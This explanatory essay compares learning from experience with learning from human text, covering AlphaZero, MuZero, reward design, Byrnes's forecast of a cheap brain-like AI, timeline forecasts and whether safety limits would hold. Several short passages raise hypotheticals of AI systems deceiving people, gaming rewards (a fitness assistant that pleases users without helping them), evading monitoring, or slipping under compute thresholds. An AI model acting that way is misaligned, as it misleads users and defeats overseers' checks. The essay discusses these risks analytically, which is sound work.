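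Silver and Sutton think that when the field turned to human data, it lost the ability of game-playing agents to discover things for themselves, though language models cover far more subjects. A machine trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on human thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these views by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think a machine has to do the same.

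They also want rewards to come from what happens, rather than from a person's guess about what will happen. A model can learn that a strange-looking cake recipe is delicious if its reward comes from someone who has eaten the cake, but not if it comes from someone who has only read the recipe.

Sutton's agent has a reward from the start and changes its behaviour to get more of it, whereas LeCun's agents learn mainly by prediction and get their goals separately. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that his kind of agent would also need a world model, which it would learn from everything it senses. Reward would be a small but crucial part of that model.

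Sutton criticized language models more strongly in the interview than in the paper. He raised the grounding objection and added that a language model has no goal, because predicting a token doesn't change anything in the world. Patel replied that a model trained to solve olympiad problems does have a goal. Sutton accepted this for mathematics, but said that mathematics is more like computation, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

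### AlphaZero and MuZero

The best evidence that human data can hold a machine back comes from Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that nobody had found good rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn them. DeepMind's original AlphaGo started with records of human games and then improved by playing itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, and in 2017 it beat that version of AlphaGo 100 games to 0.

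AlphaGo Zero also had a better design, so the score exaggerates what it gained by ignoring human games. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it shared much of the new design but was first trained on human games. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of their 100 games.

AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi as well as Go. For each position, its network gives every move a probability and estimates who will win. A search then plays out promising lines and returns improved probabilities. The network learns by reducing

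loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a)·log p(a)

where v is the result the network expected, z is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), and p(a) and π(a) are the probabilities of move a before and after the search. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large weights.) Suppose the network gives one move 40 per cent and expects a draw, but the search raises the move to 75 per cent and AlphaZero wins. Training then moves the 40 towards 75 and the expected result towards 1, so the next search starts from a better network. The second term has the same form as a language model's loss. AlphaZero learns partly by imitation too, but it imitates a stronger version of itself.

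*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that after eight hours of training at Go, AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. In chess, it took four hours to overtake Stockfish, a champion program that people had refined for years. It then played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing the rest, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also found by itself the 12 openings that people play most often, so in this case a machine could rediscover human knowledge in less than a day.

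AlphaZero's search used the exact rules of each game. MuZero had to learn a substitute for them, as Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. Like LeCun's agent, it has an encoder and a predictor, and it doesn't predict the next picture. It predicts only the reward, the eventual result and the move that a search would choose, so it can ignore anything on the screen that doesn't affect the score. Unlike a JEPA, it can't succeed by representing every picture the same way, because it has to predict real rewards and results, which differ.

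MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero at Go and beat the previous best agent in 42 of 57 Atari games. Planning helped it much less in Atari than in Go, perhaps because its model of the Atari games was less accurate. The model was still useful during training. In Ms. Pacman, a comparable agent without a model or search learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

### What a game provides

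MuZero planned without being given the rules, but it practised in programs that followed them perfectly and needed almost no computing power to run. For each Atari game, it trained on 20 billion frames in 12 hours. At 60 frames a second, that is more than ten years of continuous play. A laboratory would need about 7,700 robot arms running at once to collect as much experience in the same time.

An agent can't speed up some kinds of experience. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug needs real trials, however well an AI designs it. They count this as a possible safety benefit, because it could slow down an AI that is improving itself. It would also slow down the learning that their proposal depends on.

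Sutton objects to the obvious remedy, which is to simulate more of the world. In the 2026 Sequoia interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, put forward the "big world hypothesis", that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. For example, a program can't generate reliable data about what a particular person is thinking. The interviewer replied that newer self-driving companies train mainly in simulation and do well. Javed answered that a large team of engineers has to build such a simulator and fix it whenever it fails to match the real world. He would have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

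MuZero is a small example of an agent that learns a model and then plans with it. Sutton said in the same interview that the field had no examples of this, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. Javed narrowed the claim to models with abstractions that the agent has discovered for itself. MuZero's model doesn't fit that description because it moves forward one action at a time.

Games also have a clear score, and self-play provides an opponent of the right strength. When two beginners play chess, one usually wins eventually, so even an agent that moves at random gets useful feedback. As the agent improves, so does its opponent. An open problem in biology, by contrast, is no easier for an agent that is just starting to learn.

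Finally, each game is a narrow task. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each one, and each network could play only its own game. Sutton told Patel that a single agent for all games had not been the aim, and that nothing in the method prevents it. But he also said that no current method reliably gets agents to generalize well from one situation to others. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the agents of the simulation era never progressed to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards.

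### Finding the first success

An agent that learns only from reward has to get some reward before it can learn how to get more. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with ten options of which only one is right, and the reward comes at the end. An agent that chooses at random would succeed on average once in 10²⁰ tries, which would take about three million years at a million tries a second.

Now suppose that a model has learned enough from human text to give the right option a probability of one half at each step. It would succeed about once in 2²⁰ tries, or once in a million, which would take about a second at the same speed. This is the main argument for starting with human text. The text only has to make the right choices more likely, which it can do even if it contains mistakes and doesn't include the solution.

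Human opinion could be badly wrong about one of the steps. If the model gives the right option at that step a one-in-a-million chance, it succeeds about once in 500 billion tries, which is far worse than before but still nearly 200 million times better than guessing. So AlphaGo Zero's success doesn't easily generalize to tasks like this one. In Go, self-play had already solved the problem of finding a first success, so human games had less to contribute.

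The problem also shrinks if the agent can tell that it is making progress. If it found out after each step whether it had chosen correctly, it could solve the task in at most 200 tries. Reinforcement learning agents get some of this benefit from a value function, which estimates how well things are likely to go from here. Patel asked Sutton about someone who founds a company and may wait ten years for the reward. Sutton compared this to chess, where taking a piece raises a player's estimated chance of winning, which immediately reinforces the move. Similarly, if signing a customer raises the estimated chance of success from 10 to 15 per cent, the founder's brain can reward that step immediately. But an agent has to learn its value function, and if it has never seen a success or anything that leads to one, its estimate is the same in every situation.

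Silver and Sutton's own example from mathematics began with human proofs. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, first learned from about 100,000 of them and then generated 100 million more. The human proofs were only about 0.1% of the total, but they came at the start, when a random prover would have found hardly any. Silver and Sutton also use "experience" broadly. They note that a dog learns entirely from experience even though people are part of that experience, so an agent could presumably read books and still count as learning from experience alone.

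### Sutton's case against a head start

Patel put the argument for human text to Sutton, who rejected it. He said that prior knowledge has to be a first guess about some truth, and that a language model's training contains no truth, only things people said. This objection doesn't refute the calculation above, because a model's guesses improve the odds if they favour the right options, whether or not anyone defined "right" during training. The first models to learn from automatic checks of their mathematics started with guesses of this kind.

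Sutton's historical argument is better. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that methods which rely on human knowledge have repeatedly lost to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. He told Patel that researchers could start with human knowledge and add learning later, but that in practice this has always turned out badly because they become attached to the first approach. That is an argument about researchers' habits, and the leading laboratories have since shifted a good deal of effort to reinforcement learning without giving up text.

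By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed didn't object to any amount of pretraining as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. Sutton put fluent use of language at 20 to 25 per cent of intelligence. Both still thought developers would have to train a new model from scratch with different algorithms. One algorithm would give each weight its own learning speed, so that new learning mostly preserves old skills. Another, continual backprop, keeps adding random units to a network to maintain variety.

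Sutton also argues that only the first agent would have to start from nothing. Every child has to learn about the world again, but a developer could copy a trained agent and let each copy continue learning from there. Copying doesn't help the first agent, which would still have to find its first successes.

His other main argument is that animals don't learn by copying examples. Nobody shows a baby which muscles to move, and he thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied after the Patel interview that animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run within minutes or hours, far too soon to have learned by trial and error. Evolution provided that ability, and on this view pretraining on text is a crude way for developers to give a machine a similar starting point.

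The comparison between evolution and pretraining is helpful but loose. The human genome has about three billion letters of at most 2 bits each, so it can hold about 750 megabytes. A model with a trillion two-byte parameters takes up 2 terabytes, more than 2,000 times as much. Evolution can't have stored detailed knowledge on that scale. What it passed on probably includes drives and a good way of learning, while pretraining mostly provides knowledge. If Levine is right that language models copy the results of human learning, they may still lack the drives and way of learning that matter most in a squirrel.

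Evolution is also an example for the other side. *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, an investor's post by Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues, points out that evolution had no intelligence to imitate and only survival as feedback. Evolution therefore shows that intelligence can arise without imitation, but it needed billions of years and an enormous number of lives, as one would expect from the calculation.

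Patel's strongest example came from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to live by hunting seals in the Arctic, and that each generation has to copy the last. Sutton agreed, but called this copying a small addition to what humans share with other animals. Even if it is a small part of what a brain does, it is a large part of what needs explaining about superintelligence, since only humans do science.

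### Who writes the reward?

Even an agent that explores well needs someone to decide what counts as success. Silver and Sutton list dozens of signals that the world already provides, including exam results, profit, energy use and heart rate. They suggest a network that combines these signals to suit a user's goal and adjusts the combination when the user is unhappy.

Suppose a fitness assistant earns one point for every thousand steps its user takes and one for every hour of sleep. It can gain four points by persuading the user to sleep an hour less and walk 5,000 steps more. The tired user complains, and the system raises the value of an hour of sleep to six points. The same advice now loses a point. This correction works when users notice the harm and can trace it to the advice. An assistant could also learn to keep people satisfied without making them fitter.

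*The Missing Reward* (Wen, 2025) argues that the proposal replaces the work of collecting data with the work of designing rewards. In one example, a laboratory assistant is told to finish an enzyme test efficiently and notices that the mixture has turned acidic. The fastest fix is to pour in a strong base, which might splash someone or destroy the enzyme. Engineers could add penalties for spills and heat, but they would have to anticipate every danger, and do it again for the next task. AlphaZero never had this problem, because the rules of chess determine who has won.

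Wen proposes active inference, Friston's extension of predictive coding to action, as a replacement for rewards. The agent chooses the plan π with the lowest expected free energy, which is

G(π) = −(expected information gain) − (expected value of ln P(o | C))

where o is what the agent would observe and C stands for its preferences. Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that the mixture is strongly or weakly acidic. Measuring the acidity settles the question, for an information gain of ln 2, or 0.69, while waiting gains nothing. If neither action affects the enzyme, the agent will measure. It has a reason to investigate even when nobody has rewarded it for doing so.

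The second term looks much like a reward. If the agent's preferences give an intact enzyme a probability of 99 per cent and a ruined one 1 per cent, the natural logarithms of those probabilities differ by 4.6, and the agent behaves as if saving the enzyme earned it 4.6 points. Someone still has to choose these probabilities or find a way for the agent to learn them. Wen also suggests using a language model as the agent's model of the world. That could give the agent common sense about splashing acid, but it would no longer be learning from its own experience alone.

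The best-known recent agent of this kind is AXIOM, which Friston and colleagues at the company Verses presented in 2025. They tested it on ten simple arcade-style games that they had designed, with only 10,000 steps of play in each. AXIOM did as well as or better than a version of Dreamer, with far fewer parameters and without backpropagation. It learns quickly partly because its designers built in the assumption that the world consists of separate objects that move and collide, which suits such games. The results are good evidence that a machine can learn a small world from little experience. But AXIOM also received a signal from the games when it scored, so the results don't show whether active inference can work without rewards that people have written.

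### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the investor Sequoia, says the company plans to build a "superlearner" that will learn everything from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs in "a world built to teach it", without pretraining or imitation. This goes further than Silver and Sutton's paper, in which they expect agents to learn *predominantly* from experience. The plan also seems to need the sort of artificial world that Sutton distrusts.

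David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September it added six "cofounders" (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar is the team's best-known success in a complicated game, but it began by imitating records of human games, the kind of head start that Ineffable plans to do without.

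Sutton and Javed launched Oak Lab in July. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, the lab eventually wants to build a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan as events unfold while using only 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Javed admits that today, storing that many parameters would by itself take more power than that. He and Sutton are counting on hardware to become about a hundred times more efficient in ten years, so that a machine that now needs 2,000 watts would need only 20.

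Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models before founding Core Automation, shares part of this view. He regards continual learning as one of the last missing pieces, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. A system that learns continually could still start from a language model.

So far these companies have announced mostly money, staff and plans, and the strongest evidence for learning without human data is still AlphaZero and MuZero. Javed expects the new methods to do worse than language models before they do better, and thinks the large laboratories are too committed to their products to accept that. If he is right, poor early results from Oak Lab would be only weak evidence against the idea.

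## If language models fall short, how soon could another design replace them?

Byrnes thinks superintelligence may not be far off even if language models fall short, although the companies pursuing other designs have little to show so far. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that there is a fairly simple general method of learning which nobody has discovered yet. Once it starts to produce impressive results, he thinks, superintelligence could follow within two years and with very little computing power.

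Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks the units all start out more or less random and learn in much the same way, whether they end up handling sight or algebra. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the six layers do. Anyone with a complete theory could turn it into a program that learns as a cortex does, but the programs written so far are only toys. A person can learn industrial design without a team of engineers first collecting data and building a training environment, and Byrnes expects the next kind of AI to be able to do the same.

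Byrnes answers the common objection that someone would have found such a method by now if it existed. He notes that some valuable ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, came surprisingly late, and that the Riemann hypothesis was then still unproved despite a million-dollar prize.

He puts numbers on his forecast, all of them guesses:

- Training a human-level system from scratch would take about one gaming graphics card, and a thousandth of the computing that developers were using to train LLMs in 2022.
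- Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. The AI 2027 scenario, which assumes LLMs, allows millions.
- That stretch would last two years at most, and perhaps only days if a single training run covered all of it.
- The new method will probably arrive 5 to 25 years after June 2025, when he wrote, so between 2030 and 2050.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 mostly in 2022, using about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each, could perform a thousandth of that, 2 × 10²², in about 23 days. Byrnes expects researchers to use at least that much equipment, since a single gaming card might need many months.

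Byrnes has since stopped saying that LLMs will plateau, because a system such as a chess program can keep improving in some respects and never improve in others. He now says that LLMs will never match a brain in some respects. He added a note to the post in July 2026 but left the estimates unchanged.

### Is the brain's method simple and cheap?

The brain proves that a machine made of cells can learn this way on about 20 watts, but the method could still be complicated or need a lot of computing power to run on a computer.

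Byrnes argues that the brain's learning method is simple because the genome, which has to contain the instructions for building a brain, is small. But if 1 per cent of the genome's 750 megabytes described how the brain learns, that would be equivalent to 150,000 lines of code at 50 characters a line. A programmer can write the core of an LLM's training in a few hundred lines, so the genome has room for a far more complicated learning method. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote a reply to Byrnes, thinks the brain's method probably is more complicated.

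Byrnes also points out that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. This suggests that once the basic method existed, a bigger brain and some adjustments were enough to get from fishing for termites to building rockets. But it doesn't show that the method was easy to find. Evolution had been working on animal brains for hundreds of millions of years by then, and discovering a method can take a very long search even if running it takes little computation.

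Readers of the post disagreed about what else evolution implies. One argued that evolution works in small steps, each of which had to be useful to some animal, so researchers should come across useful partial versions on the way. Another replied that researchers needn't follow evolution's order. Someone who copies a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place, even though engineers developed the engine from simpler ones that ran.

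The claim about cost is harder to accept. The brain has very roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. At one byte each, they would fill 150 terabytes, nearly 5,000 times the memory of a gaming card with 32 gigabytes. Byrnes bases his estimate on the calculations he thinks the brain is doing, which he believes a computer could do with far less memory, rather than on a count of synapses.

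The brain's size alone can't explain much of why it needs so little data, even though larger networks learn more from each example. In the scaling law that Williamson gives, suppose that a shortage of parameters and a shortage of data add equally to the loss. An infinitely large model would have no loss from a shortage of parameters, so the loss from a shortage of data could double without raising the total. With β at 0.3, that model would need a tenth of the data to reach the same loss, but a child needs less than 1/200,000 of the words.

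Children also learn from what they see and do, and they choose what to pay attention to. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the brain's efficiency, says that choosing well could in theory account for the whole gap, but that what children actually choose doesn't look all that informative. So there is a decent case that the brain has a better way of learning, though it may not take less computing. A system can learn more from each example by doing more computing on it, as Dreamer does when it practises inside its world model.

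### Would the change be sudden?

Byrnes expects the last stretch to be short because a brain-like system would have to reach the human level by working everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. An LLM gets much of its ability by imitating people, which takes it a long way quickly and then, he thinks, leaves it stuck. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no shared language invented one with its own grammar, which an LLM trained on text without grammar would not do. Byrnes thinks that by the time a system can learn like this well enough to do intellectual work that LLMs can't, its developers will have solved all the hard problems. They could then give it more neurons, run it faster and make more copies of it.

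Greenblatt expects a more gradual change, starting with a crude version of the new method. If the crude version needed a thousand times as much computing as the finished one, it would take 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Byrnes's figures, about as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The largest companies now have much more computing than that, so they could train and use the crude version while researchers were still making it efficient. Greenblatt thinks this would happen more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, and that the crude version would already automate large parts of AI research.

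Greenblatt also disputes the comparison with AlphaZero. Programs took many years to pass through the human range at chess and Go, and he estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computing to get from a skilled player's level to far beyond the best players. For AI in general he expects slower gains near the top of the human range, about 1.2 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in computing. Going from a skilled level to far beyond the best is a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations, which at that rate would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or roughly 38,000, times more computing. If the starting point really were one gaming card, a large company could supply the 38,000 needed. Greenblatt's case for a gradual change therefore depends mostly on Byrnes being wrong about the starting point.

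Greenblatt also suggests mixing the new method with imitation, or with an LLM, to get useful results sooner. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. In his example, a person who hears a baffling remark says "huh?", while a language model learns to make the same remark in the same situation. Greenblatt replied that people do learn from what others say, and that developers only need to find some use for the data. The history of Go supports his view, since the program that beat Lee Sedol was first trained on human games.

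They also disagree about how learning methods improve. A new design would need years of refinement if progress usually takes thousands of small discoveries, but it might come together quickly if progress takes only a few big ideas. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested several of the main innovations in small experiments and could account for less than a factor of ten. Other innovations in the literature contributed less than another factor of ten. Most of the gain came from changes that help more at larger scales, such as the switch to the transformer, according to MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

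Byrnes uses these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, the core learning algorithm has become only about ten times more efficient since 2018. His earlier estimate was three to five times. One of his checks is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and costs $73 in computing to train, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so GPT-2 cost in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this drop combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning to the hardware and 8 from better data. He admits that he isn't an expert on LLMs and wrote the post quickly.

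Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Kaplan's account seems to contradict Byrnes's, but the two are compatible if Kaplan's "algorithmic" includes better data and reinforcement learning, which Byrnes counts separately. Even then, Kaplan's account gives some support to Greenblatt, because people also had to discover those improvements, which took years.

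### Could language models find their own successor?

Byrnes doubts that LLMs will discover the new method. He expects them to be useful in the way that Google and PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks, are. That comparison has become harder to defend since June 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute says in a November 2026 letter, reported by Inc. Russia, that Claude did most of the work in 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The average OpenAI researcher directs agents that do nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work every day. Many of these figures are the companies' own estimates, and Anthropic has not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model. The institute also says that models' inability to interpret ambiguous results by themselves could slow progress.

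Byrnes's own example now counts against him too. Seventeen months after he named the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that might simply be hard, a mathematician proved it with Claude. The search for a new learning method lacks an automatic checker as good as the one mathematics has. Still, if the new method needs as little computing as Byrnes thinks, LLM agents could test a great many candidates. But on his account a candidate looks unimpressive until it is nearly finished, so the agents might learn little from early tests.

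Byrnes adds that he isn't sure it matters who finds the new method. He is concerned with what happens afterwards, which would be the same if an LLM had found it.

### Nine years since the transformer

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts for the sake of argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) that language models will fall short, and asks how long a new paradigm would take to arrive. The transformer had appeared nine years earlier, in 2017. Alexander applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has.

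One can derive his numbers by assuming that today is a random moment in the gap between the last big advance and the next. The fraction of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the last advance came t years ago, the wait will be longer than s more years whenever that fraction is below t/(t + s). So

P(wait longer than s years) = t / (t + s)

With t = 9, the chance of waiting more than nine years is 9/18, or a half. The chance of waiting more than three is 9/12, so the chance of an advance within three years is 25 per cent. If the critics think the advance must be as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25 per cent chance of an advance within about five. Alexander notes that people who believe in LLMs expect to wait roughly three to five years anyway.

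The same formula gives a 26 per cent chance that the wait will be longer than 25 years, so it doesn't justify a confident prediction of either a short or a long wait. Its estimate also depends heavily on the size of the missing advance. Alexander's list of landmarks includes chain-of-thought reasoning, from 2024. The median wait is two years if another advance of that size would be enough, but about 70 years if it takes one as fundamental as the neural network, from the 1950s.

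An advance as big as the transformer might also be the wrong one. If only one such advance in three would lead to superintelligence, the chance that the next one arrives within three years and is the right one falls from 25 to about 8 per cent. And the gaps on Alexander's own list vary a lot. Nine years after the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, the rule would have given the same median of nine years, but the next landmark took 34. (The formula gave a wait that long a 21 per cent chance, so this doesn't refute it.)

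Alexander thinks the rule is, if anything, too cautious, because the field has far more researchers than before and AI has begun to help them. A new design would also spread faster than the transformer did. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and developers spent most of that time scaling up to sizes they can now reach at once. But he also says the leading laboratories won't risk a new design while LLMs keep improving, which could delay one. If LLMs stall, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try proposals they already have, which assumes that one of those proposals works.

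The formula uses only one fact about AI, a date, so it can't outweigh evidence about how close any particular design is. It is still a fair answer to someone who says, without giving a reason, that a new paradigm must be decades away.

### What forecasters expect

In early 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, and 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question wasn't about superintelligence, and respondents who doubted scaling could still have expected LLMs with new kinds of training to reach AGI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also argued that the "age of scaling" had given way to another age of research, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The same article found little hard evidence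 that scaling was about to stop working.

Forecasts have moved sharply since then, at least among specialist forecasters. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) reported that AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his expected date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates barely changed in August. In November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. The AI Futures Project's own model had given an acceleration of that size less than a 4 per cent chance.

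In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Later in November Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a chance of over 50 per cent, provisionally 65, that "minimal AGI", a much lower bar than superintelligence, will arrive before 2028.

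Some people who follow the subject closely disagree. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and warns that some people are overreacting. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outsiders can't check the most important evidence because Anthropic redacted it.

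These forecasts mostly extrapolate the progress of systems built on LLMs, so they can't show whether such systems have a limit. A trend looks the same shortly before a limit as it does without one. But if the November forecasts are even roughly right, LLMs will either reach superintelligence before Byrnes's window opens in 2030 or visibly stall. If they stall, researchers would start looking for a replacement with far better research tools than anyone had in 2025.

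### Would today's safety tests and limits still work?

Most safety research is now about language models. Much of what makes them manageable comes from human text, in which people who describe themselves as honest and helpful usually act that way. Developers can therefore describe a decent character and train a model to stay in it. A system that had learned mainly from rewards would lack these habits, and Byrnes expects it to deceive people whenever deception works. It would also keep learning, so it might acquire a dangerous skill a week after testers found that it lacked it.

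Some proposed limits apply only to language models. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggested that developers track progress by how well their base models predict text. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would commit not to go past a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A robot that learns from video has no comparable number. The measure has trouble even with LLMs, because it ignores reinforcement learning. IT之家 gives these figures from Kaplan's comparison, with scores on a general index of ability:

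| Model | Loss on text | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan would add tests of finished models, direct checks on whether they can evade monitoring, and independent auditors inside the companies. Those measures would apply to another design better than the limit would, provided that a company with auditors developed it.

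Limits on computing have a similar weakness. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10²⁶. Byrnes's system, at 2 × 10²², would fall below these thresholds by factors of 500 and 5,000. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to train it. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the computing that companies use to make AI more capable, and treats activities that use little computing as negligible. Those would include the small experiments with new learning methods that worry Byrnes. He sees almost no prospect of regulating such experiments, because that would mean stopping people from running toy models and publishing the results.

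If Greenblatt is right, limits on large data centres would hold back a new design for a while, because its first useful version would need such a data centre. The limits also constrain LLMs more than one might expect. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the chip-hours that Meta had used for a comparable Llama model, but the most effective of DeepSeek's techniques work best at large scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* draws the related conclusion that limiting algorithms without limiting computing would probably be ineffective.

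However, no fixed threshold would hold for long. Researchers have estimated that the computing needed to match a given ability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the factor at 16 to 60 for recent models that are catching up with the frontier. At a factor of 3, the computing needed for an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall to Byrnes's 2 × 10²² in about eight years. At 16 it would take about three years, and at 60 about two. These rates may well not last, but even if only the slowest continued, the threshold would be obsolete within Byrnes's window.

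### Why LeCun and Byrnes disagree about control

LeCun expects his design to be easier to control than an LLM, because it compares the predicted results of its plans before it acts, and its designers decide what counts as a bad result. Suppose a robot has to carry soup across a room. Each second adds 1 point to a plan's penalty, and a guardrail adds 100 points if the robot would hit someone. The direct route takes 5 seconds but runs into a guest, so its penalty is 105. The way round takes 12 seconds, so its penalty is 12. The robot goes round, and rewording the request can't remove the guardrail.

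The guardrail depends on accurate predictions. If the robot's encoder has learned to leave out anything below table height, a toddler on the direct route adds nothing to the cost, and the robot goes straight ahead. Better training could fix that. Byrnes's worry would remain even if every prediction were perfect, because someone still has to define the costs. LeCun suggests building in discomfort at people's pain. An agent that detects pain from faces and cries can reduce that discomfort by helping, or by moving to where it can't see or hear anyone. The better it is at planning, the more ways it will find to avoid seeing or hearing people in pain.

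Byrnes also complains that nearly everyone he knows of who is trying to replace LLMs describes the work as a contribution to safety, using words such as "controllability" and "robustness". He thinks they are sincere but mistaken, and that campaigns against LLMs can end up helping their work.

Byrnes thinks the problem can be solved. Human brains also run on built-in drives, yet most people care about their friends. He studies how the brain produces that concern, hoping to build something similar into a machine. By his estimates, anyone who waits to start this work until the new design looks promising will have at most two years to finish it.
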